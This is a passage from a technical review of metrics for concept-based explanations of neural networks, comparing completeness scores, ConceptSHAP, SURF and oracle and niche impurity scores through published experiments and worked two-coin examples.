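If the concepts determine the label, both terms on the right are zero and the input adds no information about the label. When labels are noisy, the input may add no information even though the concepts don't determine the label. Suppose y is c1 OR c2, but annotators record the wrong answer at random for 10% of inputs. Knowing both concepts leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the recorded label, which neither the input nor more annotated concepts can reduce. H(Y | C) is then above zero although I(Y; X | C) is zero. Almudévar and colleagues treat the two conditions as equivalent, which is correct only if the input and the concepts together determine the label.

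Completeness can also mean that the concept scores inside a trained model are enough to reproduce its predictions. This can be true even when the annotations are incomplete. In the three-sign task of Mahinpei and colleagues, for example, information about the sign missing from the annotations leaked into the concept scores.

According to Espinosa Zarlenga, real annotations are usually incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a future task will need. Models with automatically generated concepts also tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign that the generated concept sets lack information. But inaccurate concept detectors could produce the same gap. In an experiment with soft CBMs on CUB, reducing the number of training concepts hurt independently trained models more than models whose training allows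 more leakage.

The full CUB set is complete by construction as long as no two species share a pattern of labels, because each label applies to a whole species rather than to a single photograph.

Parisini and colleagues recommend checking, before designing a model, whether the annotated concepts predict the task. A simple check is to compare the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true concept labels with that of one trained on the input. Verghese and colleagues found that users' later corrections did more harm when the concept set was incomplete.

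### How the score works

Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced the completeness score in 2020, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted a check on methods that look for concepts inside an already trained network. Such a method may return ten concepts that each affect the prediction, with no guarantee that the ten together explain it. The score takes five steps:

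1. Split the network at one layer. The first part turns the input x into activations φ(x), a list of d numbers, and the second part h turns the activations into a prediction.
2. Represent each of the m concepts by a direction in activation space (a vector of length 1), and take the dot product of φ(x) with each direction. A large product means that the input is close to the concept. Set products below a threshold β to 0, since a low product says little except that the input is not close.
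3. Rescale the m results to unit length, for numerical stability. These are the concept scores s(x).
4. Train a map g from the concept scores back to activations, and feed the result into h, which stays frozen. Yeh and colleagues used a small network with 500 hidden units for g.
5. Measure how often h(g(s(x))) matches the true task label on validation data.

In a convolutional network, the chosen layer has separate activations for many overlapping patches of the image, and each patch gets its own concept scores. If a is the accuracy from step 5 under the best possible g, b is the accuracy of the original network, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, then

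completeness score = (a − r) / (b − r)

Suppose a network classifies inputs into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy, where chance accuracy is 10%. If predictions from the concept scores are 74% accurate, the completeness score is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.8. An accuracy of 90% would give a score of 1, and 10% would give 0.

Freezing h makes the score depend on the model under study. A new classifier trained directly on the concept scores would measure how much information they contain about the label, whether or not the rest of the network could use it. Freezing h also reduces computation, since only g needs training.

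The formula measures both accuracies against the true labels, although Yeh and colleagues present the score as a test of whether concepts explain a model's predictions. On a yes-or-no task, two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time could disagree on 20% of inputs, because they make their mistakes on different ones, and still give a score of 1. The score can exceed 1 if g corrects some of the network's mistakes. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by using the model's own predictions in place of the labels.

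A completeness score applies to a set of concepts as a whole, and removing one concept can reduce it from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that computes the exclusive OR of m fair coins. All m coins together score 1, but any m − 1 of them score 0, because the missing coin decides the answer.

For a CBM with no side channel, the score of the concept layer itself is 1 almost by definition, because the map g can pass the values on unchanged and the label predictor then gives its usual answers. The score is more informative when the user sees something other than what the label predictor receives, as in a CEM. Saralajew and colleagues' probe results on CUB allow a rough estimate, with chance accuracy at about 0.5% for 200 species. Their CEM reaches 76.9% accuracy and the probe on its visible probabilities reaches 69.7%, which gives a score of (69.7 − 0.5) / (76.9 − 0.5)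 = 0.91. The same calculation gives 0.95 for their ordinary CBM, where the true value should be 1, so about half of the CEM's shortfall may come from imperfect fitting.

Both two-coin models also score 1. With g passing the values on unchanged, the leaky and the clean model each answer correctly in all four rows, and (1 − r) / (1 − r) is 1 for any level of chance. (The calculation has to skip the rescaling in step 3. Rescaling would turn both (0.05, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.95) into (0.71, 0.71), erasing the difference between two absent concepts and two present ones.)

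### Sharing the score among concepts

*ConceptSHAP* divides the completeness score among the individual concepts. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Write η(S) for the completeness score of a set S. The share of concept i is

sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S and i together) − η(S) ]

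This is the same as adding the concepts one at a time, recording how much concept i raises the score, and averaging that increase over all possible orders.

Two concepts can be added in only two orders. Suppose "stripes" alone scores 0.6, "hooves" alone scores 0.3 and both together score 0.8. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.5 if they come second, so their share is the average, 0.55. Hooves add 0.3 or 0.2, so their share is 0.25. The shares add up to 0.8, the score of the full set. Yeh and colleagues chose Shapley values because no other division satisfies a standard list of requirements, including that the shares add up to the total and that a concept that never adds anything gets zero.

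In the two-coin models, always answering 1 is right 75% of the time, so the table takes 75% as chance.

| Concept values available to g | Leaky model: accuracy | Leaky model: score | Clean model: accuracy | Clean model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| Concept 1 only | 100% | 1 | 75% | 0 |
| Concept 2 only | 100% | 1 | 75% | 0 |
| Both | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The rows for single concepts show the leakage, since an accurate value of c1 alone could not determine c1 OR c2. ConceptSHAP removes this difference by averaging over the order in which concepts are added. In the leaky model, each concept adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, and the reverse is true in the clean model, so all four shares are 0.5. The leaky model's concept 2 gets half the credit although the label predictor never uses it, because g can copy concept 2's value into the place of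 concept 1.

### The evidence from Yeh and colleagues

Yeh and colleagues also used the completeness score to find concepts. Their method searches for directions that score high, and a second term in the objective rewards *coherence*. A direction is coherent if it lies close to its nearest image patches and far from the other directions.

They tested it on synthetic images with up to 15 coloured shapes, each present with probability one half. A network learned 15 yes-or-no targets that depended only on the first five shapes, such as "shape 2 XOR shape 3", and reached 99.9% accuracy. The correct concepts were therefore known to be those five shapes, and each method had to find five concepts.

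Twenty graduate students then looked at the ten nearest patches for each concept and picked the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges. The comparison methods were k-means clustering; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation; and ACE, which clusters pieces of images and keeps the clusters that matter most to the prediction. In the table, "correct" is the average number of relevant shapes a student identified, and "agreed" is the number of answers that matched the most common answer.

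| Method | Correct, out of 5 | Agreed, out of 5 | Automatic match with the true shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, on patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| ACE, on image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not computed |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.86 |
| Completeness plus coherence | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The students mostly agreed with one another even when a method had found the wrong shapes, so agreement about what a concept shows is weak evidence that the concept matters to the model. Yeh and colleagues found that the other methods often returned the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or highlighted irrelevant patches. The winning method optimised both completeness and coherence, so the experiment supports the combination more strongly than it supports completeness alone.

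A second study used photographs of 50 kinds of animals and a network with 90% accuracy. Ten people saw four patches for a concept and had to pick a fifth from three options. They were right 73% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, compared with 33% for guessing. These figures are rough because the study used only three concepts per method. Yeh and colleagues also prove that, under strict assumptions, the PCA directions maximise a measure closely related to the completeness score, so the most complete directions can be ones that people cannot recognise.

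They also found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews, with a completeness score of 0.97. The classifier had 90% accuracy and chance is 50%, so this score means the four concepts alone gave about 89% accuracy. Two concepts matched negative phrases and two matched positive ones. Adding five phrases typical of a concept to each test review changed the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103 and 0.364 for the two negative concepts, and to 0.594 and 0.678 for the two positive ones. Adding random sentences gave 0.498. This experiment tests what the model responds to, which the completeness score does not measure.

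Of the two negative concepts, ConceptSHAP gave the one with the stronger effect the smaller share. That concept lowered predictions to 0.103 and had a share of 0.280, while the other lowered them only to 0.364 and had a share of 0.306. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the weaker concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the stronger one misses. The four shares add up to 0.901 rather than the full 0.97 expected in theory, possibly because Yeh and colleagues estimated them by regression. An exact calculation needs a score for each of the 2^m subsets.

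### Why meaningless directions can score well

Meaningless directions can get a completeness score of 1, because the map g can learn any function and so can undo any transformation of the activations that loses no information. Suppose a layer has two activations, (3, 1), and two directions are chosen at random, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The dot products are 2.6 and 1.8. From these, g can recover the first activation as 0.6 · 2.6 + 0.8 · 1.8 = 3 and the second as 0.8 · 2.6 − 0.6 · 1.8 = 1. The frozen part h then gives its original answer, so the completeness score is 1 as long as thresholding and rescaling don't destroy the information.

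*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves a general version of this result for linear models. If k random directions replace the concepts and the layer has d dimensions, the expected error in imitating any linear classifier falls linearly as k grows and reaches zero at k = d. Fewer directions are enough if the activations span only a lower-dimensional subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues construct a classifier that inverts the random projection within the subspace and then applies the network's original final layer.

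The same thing happens in trained models. Mahinpei and colleagues invented concepts by drawing random hyperplanes through the space of 784-pixel images and labelling each image by which side it fell on. As they added more of these concepts, task accuracy approached the 99% of a model that used the pixels directly. Accuracy rose whether the concepts were given as probabilities or binary values, though probabilities always worked better.

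Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, make the link between completeness and reconstruction exact. They measure how far the best possible function of the concept representations is from the model's own outputs, with no frozen part. A decoder that rebuilds the activations from the concepts gives an upper limit:

smallest achievable output error ≤ output error after decoding ≤ L · reconstruction error

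Here L bounds how much the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. If the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly, the concepts are complete regardless of what they represent. Kůr and colleagues therefore say the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

Their experiments also suggest that the flexibility of the learned map often matters little. On an image classifier with 5, 25 or 50 concepts from standard discovery methods, newly trained functions of the concepts reduced the output error by at most about 9% compared with simple decoding. The larger danger is that the directions preserve the activations so well that even a simple map can recover the answer.

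### A randomisation test

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested metrics for this problem by checking whether an explanation made of random concepts scores worse than a perfect one. They studied only the final, linear layer of an image classifier with 101 classes. The perfect explanation is the layer itself, with one concept per class. Each concept has the direction of its class's weight vector and an importance equal to that vector's length. They then randomised the importances, and later the directions too.

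Each metric in the comparison rebuilds the model's output from the explanation. The table gives *top-1 agreement*, the share of images for which the same class ranks first in the rebuilt output and the model's original output. ICE is a discovery method with its own metric, which rebuilds the activations without a trained map.

| Metric | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
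|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh-style map, trained with cross-entropy | 9.02% | 9.02% | 97.6% |
| Yeh-style map, trained on absolute error | 6.13% | 6.13% | 6.1% |
| ICE's metric | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF (Kumar and Ahuja's own metric) | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The version of Yeh's score in the top row reverses the correct order. Randomising the importances changes neither this score nor ICE's metric, because neither uses them.

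The 97.6% score for random concepts fits the argument about meaningless directions, because images of one class probably have typical values along a random direction, which a flexible map can learn to recognise. But the 9.02% score for the perfect explanation looks like a failure of training. Kumar and Ahuja's map received one class's concept score at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues give the map all the scores at once. Even under this restriction, a perfect map almost certainly exists. It multiplies each concept score by a fixed vector whose dot product with every concept direction is 1, and with 101 directions in 2,048 dimensions such a vector nearly always exists. Completeness is defined by the best possible g, so the true score should be near 1 in this case. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting a high score, and it also shows that a badly trained map can produce a low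 one.

### SURF, a linear alternative

*Surrogate Faithfulness* (SURF) does without a learned map. It predicts the model's score for class i by a weighted sum over that class's concepts:

predicted score for class i = sum over concepts k of (importance of k for class i) · (concept score k)

Kumar and Ahuja argue that a person who reads an explanation must do something like this calculation mentally, so a metric that needs a complicated map leaves out work that the reader has to do. SURF compares the predicted and original outputs over all classes. It measures error either as the average absolute difference between the class scores or as SURF-EMD, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, SURF-EMD is 0.2, meaning that the explanation assigns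 a fifth of the probability to a different class than the model does.

Measuring errors over all classes detects problems that top-1 agreement misses. With random importances, SURF's top-1 agreement was still 97.5%, but SURF-EMD rose from 0 to 0.862. Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class, on the same 101-class task and on predicting facial attributes.

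| Method | How it finds concepts | SURF-EMD (lower is better) | Top-1 agreement | Agreement on facial attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% | 50.7% |
| ConceptSHAP | maximising completeness | 0.882 | 6.3% | 51.0% |
| CRAFT | repeated matrix factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% | 19.6% |
| ICE | matrix factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% | 76.1% |
| MCD | subspaces instead of single directions | 0.426 | 99.4% | 96.6% |
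| HU-MCD | subspaces, from image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | a sparse code for the activations | 0.195 | 99.2% | 81.9% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. One reason is that most find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts work badly on other images. Adding concepts steadily improved MCD and HU-MCD until they levelled off, but did little for CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, and sometimes made them worse.

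The result for ConceptSHAP partly reflects a mismatch between the method and the test. Its directions are meant to work through a learned map, and its importances are shares of accuracy that weren't designed as weights for a sum. A poor result means that a reader can't predict the output by multiplying the directions by the importances, but the concepts may still contain the information needed to predict it.

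SURF also has limits. It applies only to the final layer, because a weighted sum cannot represent the nonlinear steps after an earlier layer. It passes the test with the perfect explanation by construction, since that explanation has the same linear form as SURF. That explanation consists of one direction per class, which gives a reader little more information than the class names, so concepts can have a SURF error of zero without being meaningful.

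Still, a linear description would help with the two-coin models. The leaky model's label predictor amounts to weights of 1 and 0 with a threshold of 0.10, and the clean model's OR to weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 0.5. Both descriptions reproduce the answers perfectly, and the zero weight shows that the leaky model ignores concept 2, a fact that ConceptSHAP obscures.

### Testing by deletion

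Another common approach is to remove the concepts that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far accuracy falls. Depending on the method, researchers grey out image regions, fill them in with plausible content, or set weights or concept scores to zero. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), removing the top three concepts for each image cut accuracy to 12.87%, while removing three random concepts with positive contributions cut it to 47.80%.

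Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for two reasons. First, it is unclear what value deletes a concept without disturbing the others, since zero may itself carry information. Second, deletion can create inputs or activations unlike any in the model's training, and the model's behaviour on them may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

The leaky model shows how much the replacement value matters. Its value for concept 1 is never 0. Replacing this value with 0 makes every answer 0, for an accuracy of 25%, while replacing it with its average, 0.5, makes every answer 1, for an accuracy of 75%. Changing concept 2 has no effect with either choice, which correctly indicates that the label predictor ignores it. Deletion is therefore more useful for testing whether a model uses a concept than for measuring how much the model uses it.

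*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares removing the top-ranked concepts with removing random ones, which controls for some of the damage that any deletion does. But the test ranks concepts by their contribution to the final score and then removes the largest contributions, so a large drop is almost guaranteed.

### What the score does establish

The best case for the completeness score treats it as a test of sufficiency and nothing more. Feng and colleagues show what it measures in the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, both coded as +1 and −1. The best accuracy from the concept alone is

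½ + ½ · [sum over both concept values of |average prediction given that value| · probability of that value]

Suppose 20% of images show stripes, and a model answers "zebra" for 90% of the striped images and 5% of the rest. If "zebra" counts as 1 and any other answer as −1, the average predictions are 0.8 and −0.9, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.8) = 0.94. This is how often someone who knows only whether an image shows stripes could correctly guess the model's answer. The score doesn't require training a map, so it avoids the problem that spoiled the randomisation test.

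The choice of chance level also changes the score substantially in this example. The model answers "not zebra" for 78% of images, so always guessing "not zebra" matches the model 78% of the time. Using 78% as the chance level gives a completeness score of (94 − 78) / (100 − 78) = 0.73, while using 50% gives 0.88.

Feng and colleagues contrast sufficiency with necessity, which they connect to an older method called TCAV. For example, being a cat is necessary but not sufficient for being a Persian cat. Because a concept can pass one test and fail the other, a low completeness score does not make it irrelevant.

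Yeh and colleagues added the coherence term because a complete set of concepts need not be meaningful. They say that if a set scores high but makes no sense to people, the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain. A practical safeguard is to also compute the score for the same number of random directions. If these score nearly as high, a high score is no evidence that the named concepts mean anything. A low score suggests missing information only if several separately trained maps all fail to improve it.

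## Oracle and niche impurity scores

Impurity scores directly test whether the learned value for one concept, such as "black wings", also carries information about another, such as the beak. A completeness score can't show this because it treats the concept layer as a whole. *Impurity* is the difference between how well a learned concept representation predicts other concepts and how well the true concept label does. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the *oracle impurity score* (OIS), which tests representations one at a time, and the *niche impurity score* (NIS), which tests them in groups.

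The oracle and niche impurity scores build on an informal test by Mahinpei and colleagues, who checked whether the predicted probability of one concept could predict an independent concept. With independent concepts, any success above chance is a sign of leakage. But real concepts are often correlated. Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, so an accurate value for "grey wings" will also predict grey tails to some extent. A test for leakage therefore needs a baseline for how well one concept should predict another.

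### Why disentanglement metrics do not fit

Researchers already had metrics for a similar purpose in *disentanglement learning*, a field that looks for representations in which each unit tracks one independent factor behind the data, such as an object's shape or position. Three of them are common:

- The *mutual information gap* (MIG) finds the two representations that share the most information with a true factor. It subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, divides by the factor's total uncertainty, and averages over the factors.
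- *SAP* measures the same kind of gap, but in how well the two best representations predict the factor, usually with a linear model.
- *DCI disentanglement* trains a model, such as a random forest, to predict the true factors from all the representations at once, and records how important each representation is for each factor.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, give the DCI score of representation i as

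1 + [sum over concepts j of P_ij · log_k(P_ij)]

where P_ij is the share of the representation's importance that goes to concept j. With two concepts, a representation that matters for only one of them scores 1. A 90:10 split gives 0.53, and an even split gives 0.

All three metrics penalize information about a second factor. Suppose that half of all birds have a yellow head, half have a yellow neck, and the two labels agree for 90% of birds. A perfect model outputs the true labels. Each label has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing one provides 0.53 bits about the other, so the perfect model has a MIG of 0.47. It could get a higher MIG only by making its values less accurate.

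This problem affects CUB, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found strong correlations among the ten concepts that share the most information with the species. They add that many disentanglement metrics accept only a single number per concept, which rules out vector representations. Some also require generating new inputs from chosen factor values, which is rarely possible with real photographs.

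### Building the oracle impurity score

The oracle score compares each learned representation with the true label of the same concept:

1. Split the labelled test data into 80% for training probes and 20% for scoring them.
2. For each pair of concepts i and j, train a probe to predict the true value of concept j from the learned representation of concept i. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and trained it for 25 epochs (passes through the data).
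3. Enter each probe's AUC in row i and column j of a k × k table, the *purity matrix*. The diagonal shows how well each representation predicts its own concept, and the other entries show how well it predicts the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the true label of concept i in place of the learned representation. This gives the *oracle matrix*, which contains the predictions that correlations in the data make possible.
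5. Subtract the oracle matrix from the purity matrix, take the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and multiply by 2/k.

In one line,

OIS = (2/k) · √[sum over all i and j of (purity_ij − oracle_ij)²]

An AUC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, so corresponding entries of the two matrices differ by at most 0.5. The norm is then at most k/2, and the factor 2/k scales the score to between 0 and 1. The procedure takes a lot of computation for large concept sets. With the 112 concepts of CUB, each matrix has 12,544 entries.

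In the two-coin model, the coins are independent, so the true label for one coin predicts the other with an AUC of 0.5. The leaky model's value for concept 1 is 0.05, 0.15, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on both coins, so a flexible probe can recover either coin from it. The same is true of its value for concept 2.

| Prediction | True labels | Leaky model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 from concept 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
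| c2 from concept 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c1 from concept 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c2 from concept 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oracle impurity score | | 0.707 | 0 |

The leaky model differs from the true labels by 0.5 in two entries, so its score is (2/2) · √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707. This is the highest possible score for two independent concepts that the encoder has learned perfectly, because the diagonal entries then match. For k such concepts, the maximum is √((k − 1)/k). A score of 1 would require each representation to predict every concept except its own.

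The score depends on whether a probe can recover the other concept, not on how much that concept changes the value. If the leaky encoder added 0.001 for the other coin instead of 0.1, the score would still be 0.707 with an ideal probe.

Correlated concepts don't cause problems for the oracle score as they do for MIG. In the example of yellow heads and necks, the true label of one concept predicts the other with an AUC of 0.9. An accurate representation does the same, so the difference is zero. However, if two concepts always occur together, the true label of one predicts the other with an AUC of 1, and no representation can do better. The oracle score therefore can't detect extra information about a concept that the true label already reveals.

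### Building the niche impurity score

Information about a concept can also be spread over several representations so that no single one contains it. Suppose an encoder detects an irrelevant yes-or-no feature r of the image. It adds a small amount to the value for concept 1 if r is 1, and a small amount to the value for concept 2 if exactly one of r and c3 is 1. If r is a fair coin independent of the concepts, neither value alone contains any information about c3, but the two together determine it. The oracle score would miss this because it tests one representation at a time.

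The niche score tests groups. For each true concept j it first finds the representations that are clearly related to the concept, then removes them and tests how well the others predict it:

1. Compute the absolute Pearson correlation between every learned representation and the true value of concept j. For a vector representation, use the largest correlation among its entries.
2. Choose a threshold β. The representations with a correlation above β form the *niche* of concept j.
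3. Predict concept j from the representations outside the niche and record the AUC.
4. Average the AUC over all k concepts, and then over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

Written as a formula,

NIS = ∫₀¹ [average over concepts j of AUC(c_j from representations outside its niche at β)] dβ

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues approximate the integral with thresholds 0.05 apart. For the predictions in step 3, they train one classifier on all the representations and mask the inputs that belong to the niche. A score of 0.5 is meant to indicate no impurity, and a score of 1 means representations that seem unrelated to a concept predict it perfectly.

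In the leaky model, c1 has a correlation of 0.99 with the value for concept 1 and 0.12 with the value for concept 2. At thresholds below 0.12, both values are in the niche of c1, so there is nothing left to predict c1 from and the AUC is 0.5. Above 0.12, the value for concept 2 is outside the niche, and a flexible classifier can recover c1 from it perfectly, which gives an AUC of 1. The same holds for c2, so the score is 0.12 · 0.5 + 0.88 · 1 = 0.94. The clean model scores 0.5 because the true value of one coin never helps to predict the other.

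### The original experiments

To find out which metrics detect hidden information, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made two sets of representations by hand. They drew 3,000 samples of five concepts, each defined by the sign of a normally distributed number, with a correlation of 0.25 between any two numbers. In the *pure* set, a concept's value was drawn at random from between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and from between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the *impure* set, they divided each range into 16 bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and drew the value from the matching band. Each impure value therefore determines all five concepts, even though it looks like an ordinary confident probability.

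| Metric | Pure | Impure | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | 4.69% | 22.58% | lower |
| Niche impurity | 66.25% | 72.36% | lower |
| SAP | 48.74% | 48.83% | higher |
| MIG | 99.93% | 99.93% | higher |
| R⁴ (a nonlinear relative of SAP) | 99.95% | 99.95% | higher |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99% | 99.50% | higher |

Both impurity scores separated the two sets. Of the disentanglement metrics, only DCI changed by a statistically significant amount, and the change was half a percentage point.

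The MIG result reflects how mutual information was estimated more than mutual information itself. Each impure value determines every concept, so with exact mutual information the gap would have been zero. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated mutual information from a histogram with 20 bins per axis. On values from 0 to 1, each bin is about 0.05 wide, as wide as all 16 bands together, so the histogram could hardly register the difference between the two sets. They suspected the estimate was at fault, and took the failure as a reason to use a probe's AUC instead. DCI probably missed the extra information because its predictor receives all the representations at once and can read each concept from that concept's own value with a single cut, so it doesn't need the narrow bands in the other values.

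Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested the scores on trained networks. One experiment used small pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, with five independent concepts and eight classes that depend only on those concepts. A second version of the training data gave 75% of the images a background brightness that depended on the class. Two identical CBMs, one trained on each version, predicted the concepts about equally well on clean images. But the one trained on the altered version did much worse at the task on those images and had higher impurity scores. The researchers conjecture that its concept values had also encoded the background. Measuring concept accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, but measuring task accuracy on clean images would have.

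Models with similar accuracy also responded differently to corrections. Two CBMs were trained on the same kind of pictures, one with probabilities and one with logits, and had similar concept and task accuracy. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones in random order raised the probability model's task accuracy but sharply lowered that of the logit model, which had much higher impurity scores.

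Logits and probabilities need different replacement values, so the replacement method might have caused the damage. A second comparison tested this with two logit models whose concept encoders had the same capacity but whose label predictors differed in size. The model with the smaller label predictor had higher impurity, and only that model got worse when corrected. The label predictor's size can affect the representations because it is trained jointly with the concept encoder. These comparisons of two pairs of models show that impurity and harmful corrections can occur together, but not how reliably one predicts the other.

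In another experiment, they shrank the hidden layers of a CBM trained on a synthetic tabular dataset with three independent concepts. Smaller networks had higher oracle scores, and shrinking the encoder had a larger effect than shrinking the label predictor. They suggest that a network with too little capacity has to use its concept values to carry information beyond the concepts. However, concept accuracy fell as the networks shrank, and poor concept learning also raises the oracle score, so it could explain the higher scores instead.

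### What the probe can read

The impure representation allows a check of the oracle score, because its true value follows from the construction. Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.25 have the same sign with probability

½ + arcsin(0.25)/π = 0.580

This is also the AUC with which the true label of one concept predicts another. An ideal probe on the impure values would have an AUC of 1 for every concept, so each of the 20 off-diagonal entries would differ from the oracle matrix by 0.42. The oracle score should be

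(2/5) · √(20 · 0.42²) ≈ 0.75

The reported score was 0.226, less than a third of this. The bands that hold the extra information are only about 0.003 wide, and a small network trained for 25 epochs probably can't learn a function whose output changes from one band to the next. Even using the raw values as scores, without a probe, would give about 0.29, because the concept with the most influence on the choice of band shifts the ranking noticeably.

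Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested how the scores depend on the size of the probe. For two CBMs trained on the pictures of shapes, the oracle score was nearly constant from 32 hidden units upward and the niche score from 16. They concluded that users don't need to tune the probe. But a score can level off at the wrong value, and their test varied only the probe's width, on models whose true impurity is unknown. On the one dataset where the true impurity can be calculated, the standard probe missed most of it.

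The kind of probe matters even in the leaky two-coin model. The prediction of a logistic regression on a single value can only rise or fall with that value. From concept 1, it ranks the four rows in the order 0.05, 0.15, 0.85, 0.95, which puts three of the four pairs in the right order for c2. The AUC is therefore 0.75 instead of 1, and the oracle score falls from 0.707 to 0.354.

A low oracle score is weak evidence that a representation is pure, because a small probe may miss information that the label predictor can use. The label predictor is often a small network too, so information that the probe can't extract may be of little use to it. But when the label predictor is trained jointly with the encoder, the encoder can adapt to provide information in a form that the label predictor can easily use, which doesn't happen for a probe trained afterwards. A clearly raised off-diagonal entry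 does show that the representation contains some extra information.

Small scores are also hard to interpret because of noise. The pure representation contains no extra information, so its score should be 0, and the reported 4.69% must come from errors in training and scoring the probes. An average error of 0.026 per off-diagonal entry is enough to produce it. The score squares the differences, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Parisini and colleagues found that the oracle score varies a lot when recomputed for the same model and that hard CBMs score well above zero.

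### Correlated concepts and the niche score

Unlike the oracle score, the niche score has no baseline from the true labels, so correlations in the data can raise it. In the hand-made data, the correlation between any two true concepts is 0.16. For thresholds above that, the niche of a concept contains only its own representation, which leaves the other four representations to predict the concept. The true labels of the other four concepts predict it with an AUC of about 0.65. The true labels would thus have a niche score of about 0.63, so most of the pure representation's 66.25% comes from how the concepts are related in the data. The nominal "no impurity" value of 0.5 applies only to independent concepts.

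An ideal classifier would give the impure representation a niche score above 90%, but the reported score is 72.36%. Masking may explain part of the gap. A classifier trained on all five values can predict each concept from that concept's own value, so training does little to make it learn the fine bands in the others. When that value is then masked, the prediction depends on whatever the classifier learned from the remaining values.

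A representation can also get a low niche score by containing little information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CBMs with several *variational autoencoders*, networks that learn to compress and rebuild images. Some were trained without labels, and others on pairs of images that shared at least one factor. The models trained on pairs had lower niche scores, but a classifier given their entire representation was also worse at predicting the concepts, so part of their apparent purity came from lost information. Computing the niche score of the true labels and the concept accuracy of the full representation would guard against both misreadings.

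### Poorly learned concepts

The oracle score has the opposite problem because it counts lost information as impurity. The diagonal entries of the purity matrix measure how well each representation predicts its own concept, and any shortfall there adds to the score. For example, a third two-coin model that always outputs 0.5 for both concepts contains no information about them, so every entry of its purity matrix is 0.5. The off-diagonal entries match those for the true labels, but both diagonal entries are 0.5 too low.

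| Two-coin model | Concept accuracy | Oracle impurity | Niche impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leaky | 100% | 0.707 | 0.94 |
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0.707 | 0.5 |

With two concepts, the oracle score is the same for a model that has learned nothing and for one that has learned both concepts perfectly but leaks each into the other's representation. If every representation is useless and the concepts are independent, the score for k concepts is 1/√k, which falls from 0.41 for six concepts to 0.09 for 112.

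*Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) reports oracle scores for CBMs that predict whether a lung nodule is malignant from six concepts, such as how spiky or sharply outlined it is, with radiologists' ratings as the concept labels. The oracle score is built from a sum of squares, so its square splits exactly into a diagonal and an off-diagonal part. In these models, the diagonal contributed 54–60% of the squared score, although it holds only 6 of the 36 entries, so more than half of the apparent impurity came from concepts that the model had learned poorly.

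Parveen and Zia therefore report separate scores for how well each representation predicts its own concept and how much better it predicts the other concepts than the true labels do. They used these scores to study a design that reads each concept from its own group of internal channels. In an earlier version of the model, the two scores showed that this design slightly reduced leakage. In the final version, the representations predicted other concepts as well as correlations among the true concepts imply. The combined oracle score showed neither result, and it ranked two of their models in the wrong order.

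Squaring also hides the direction of the off-diagonal differences, so a representation that predicts other concepts worse than the true label does gets the same penalty as one that predicts them better. Inaccurate detectors often predict other concepts worse, since a bad detector for "grey wings" is also a bad predictor of grey tails. Computing the score already requires both matrices, so researchers can easily publish them or at least report the positive off-diagonal differences separately.

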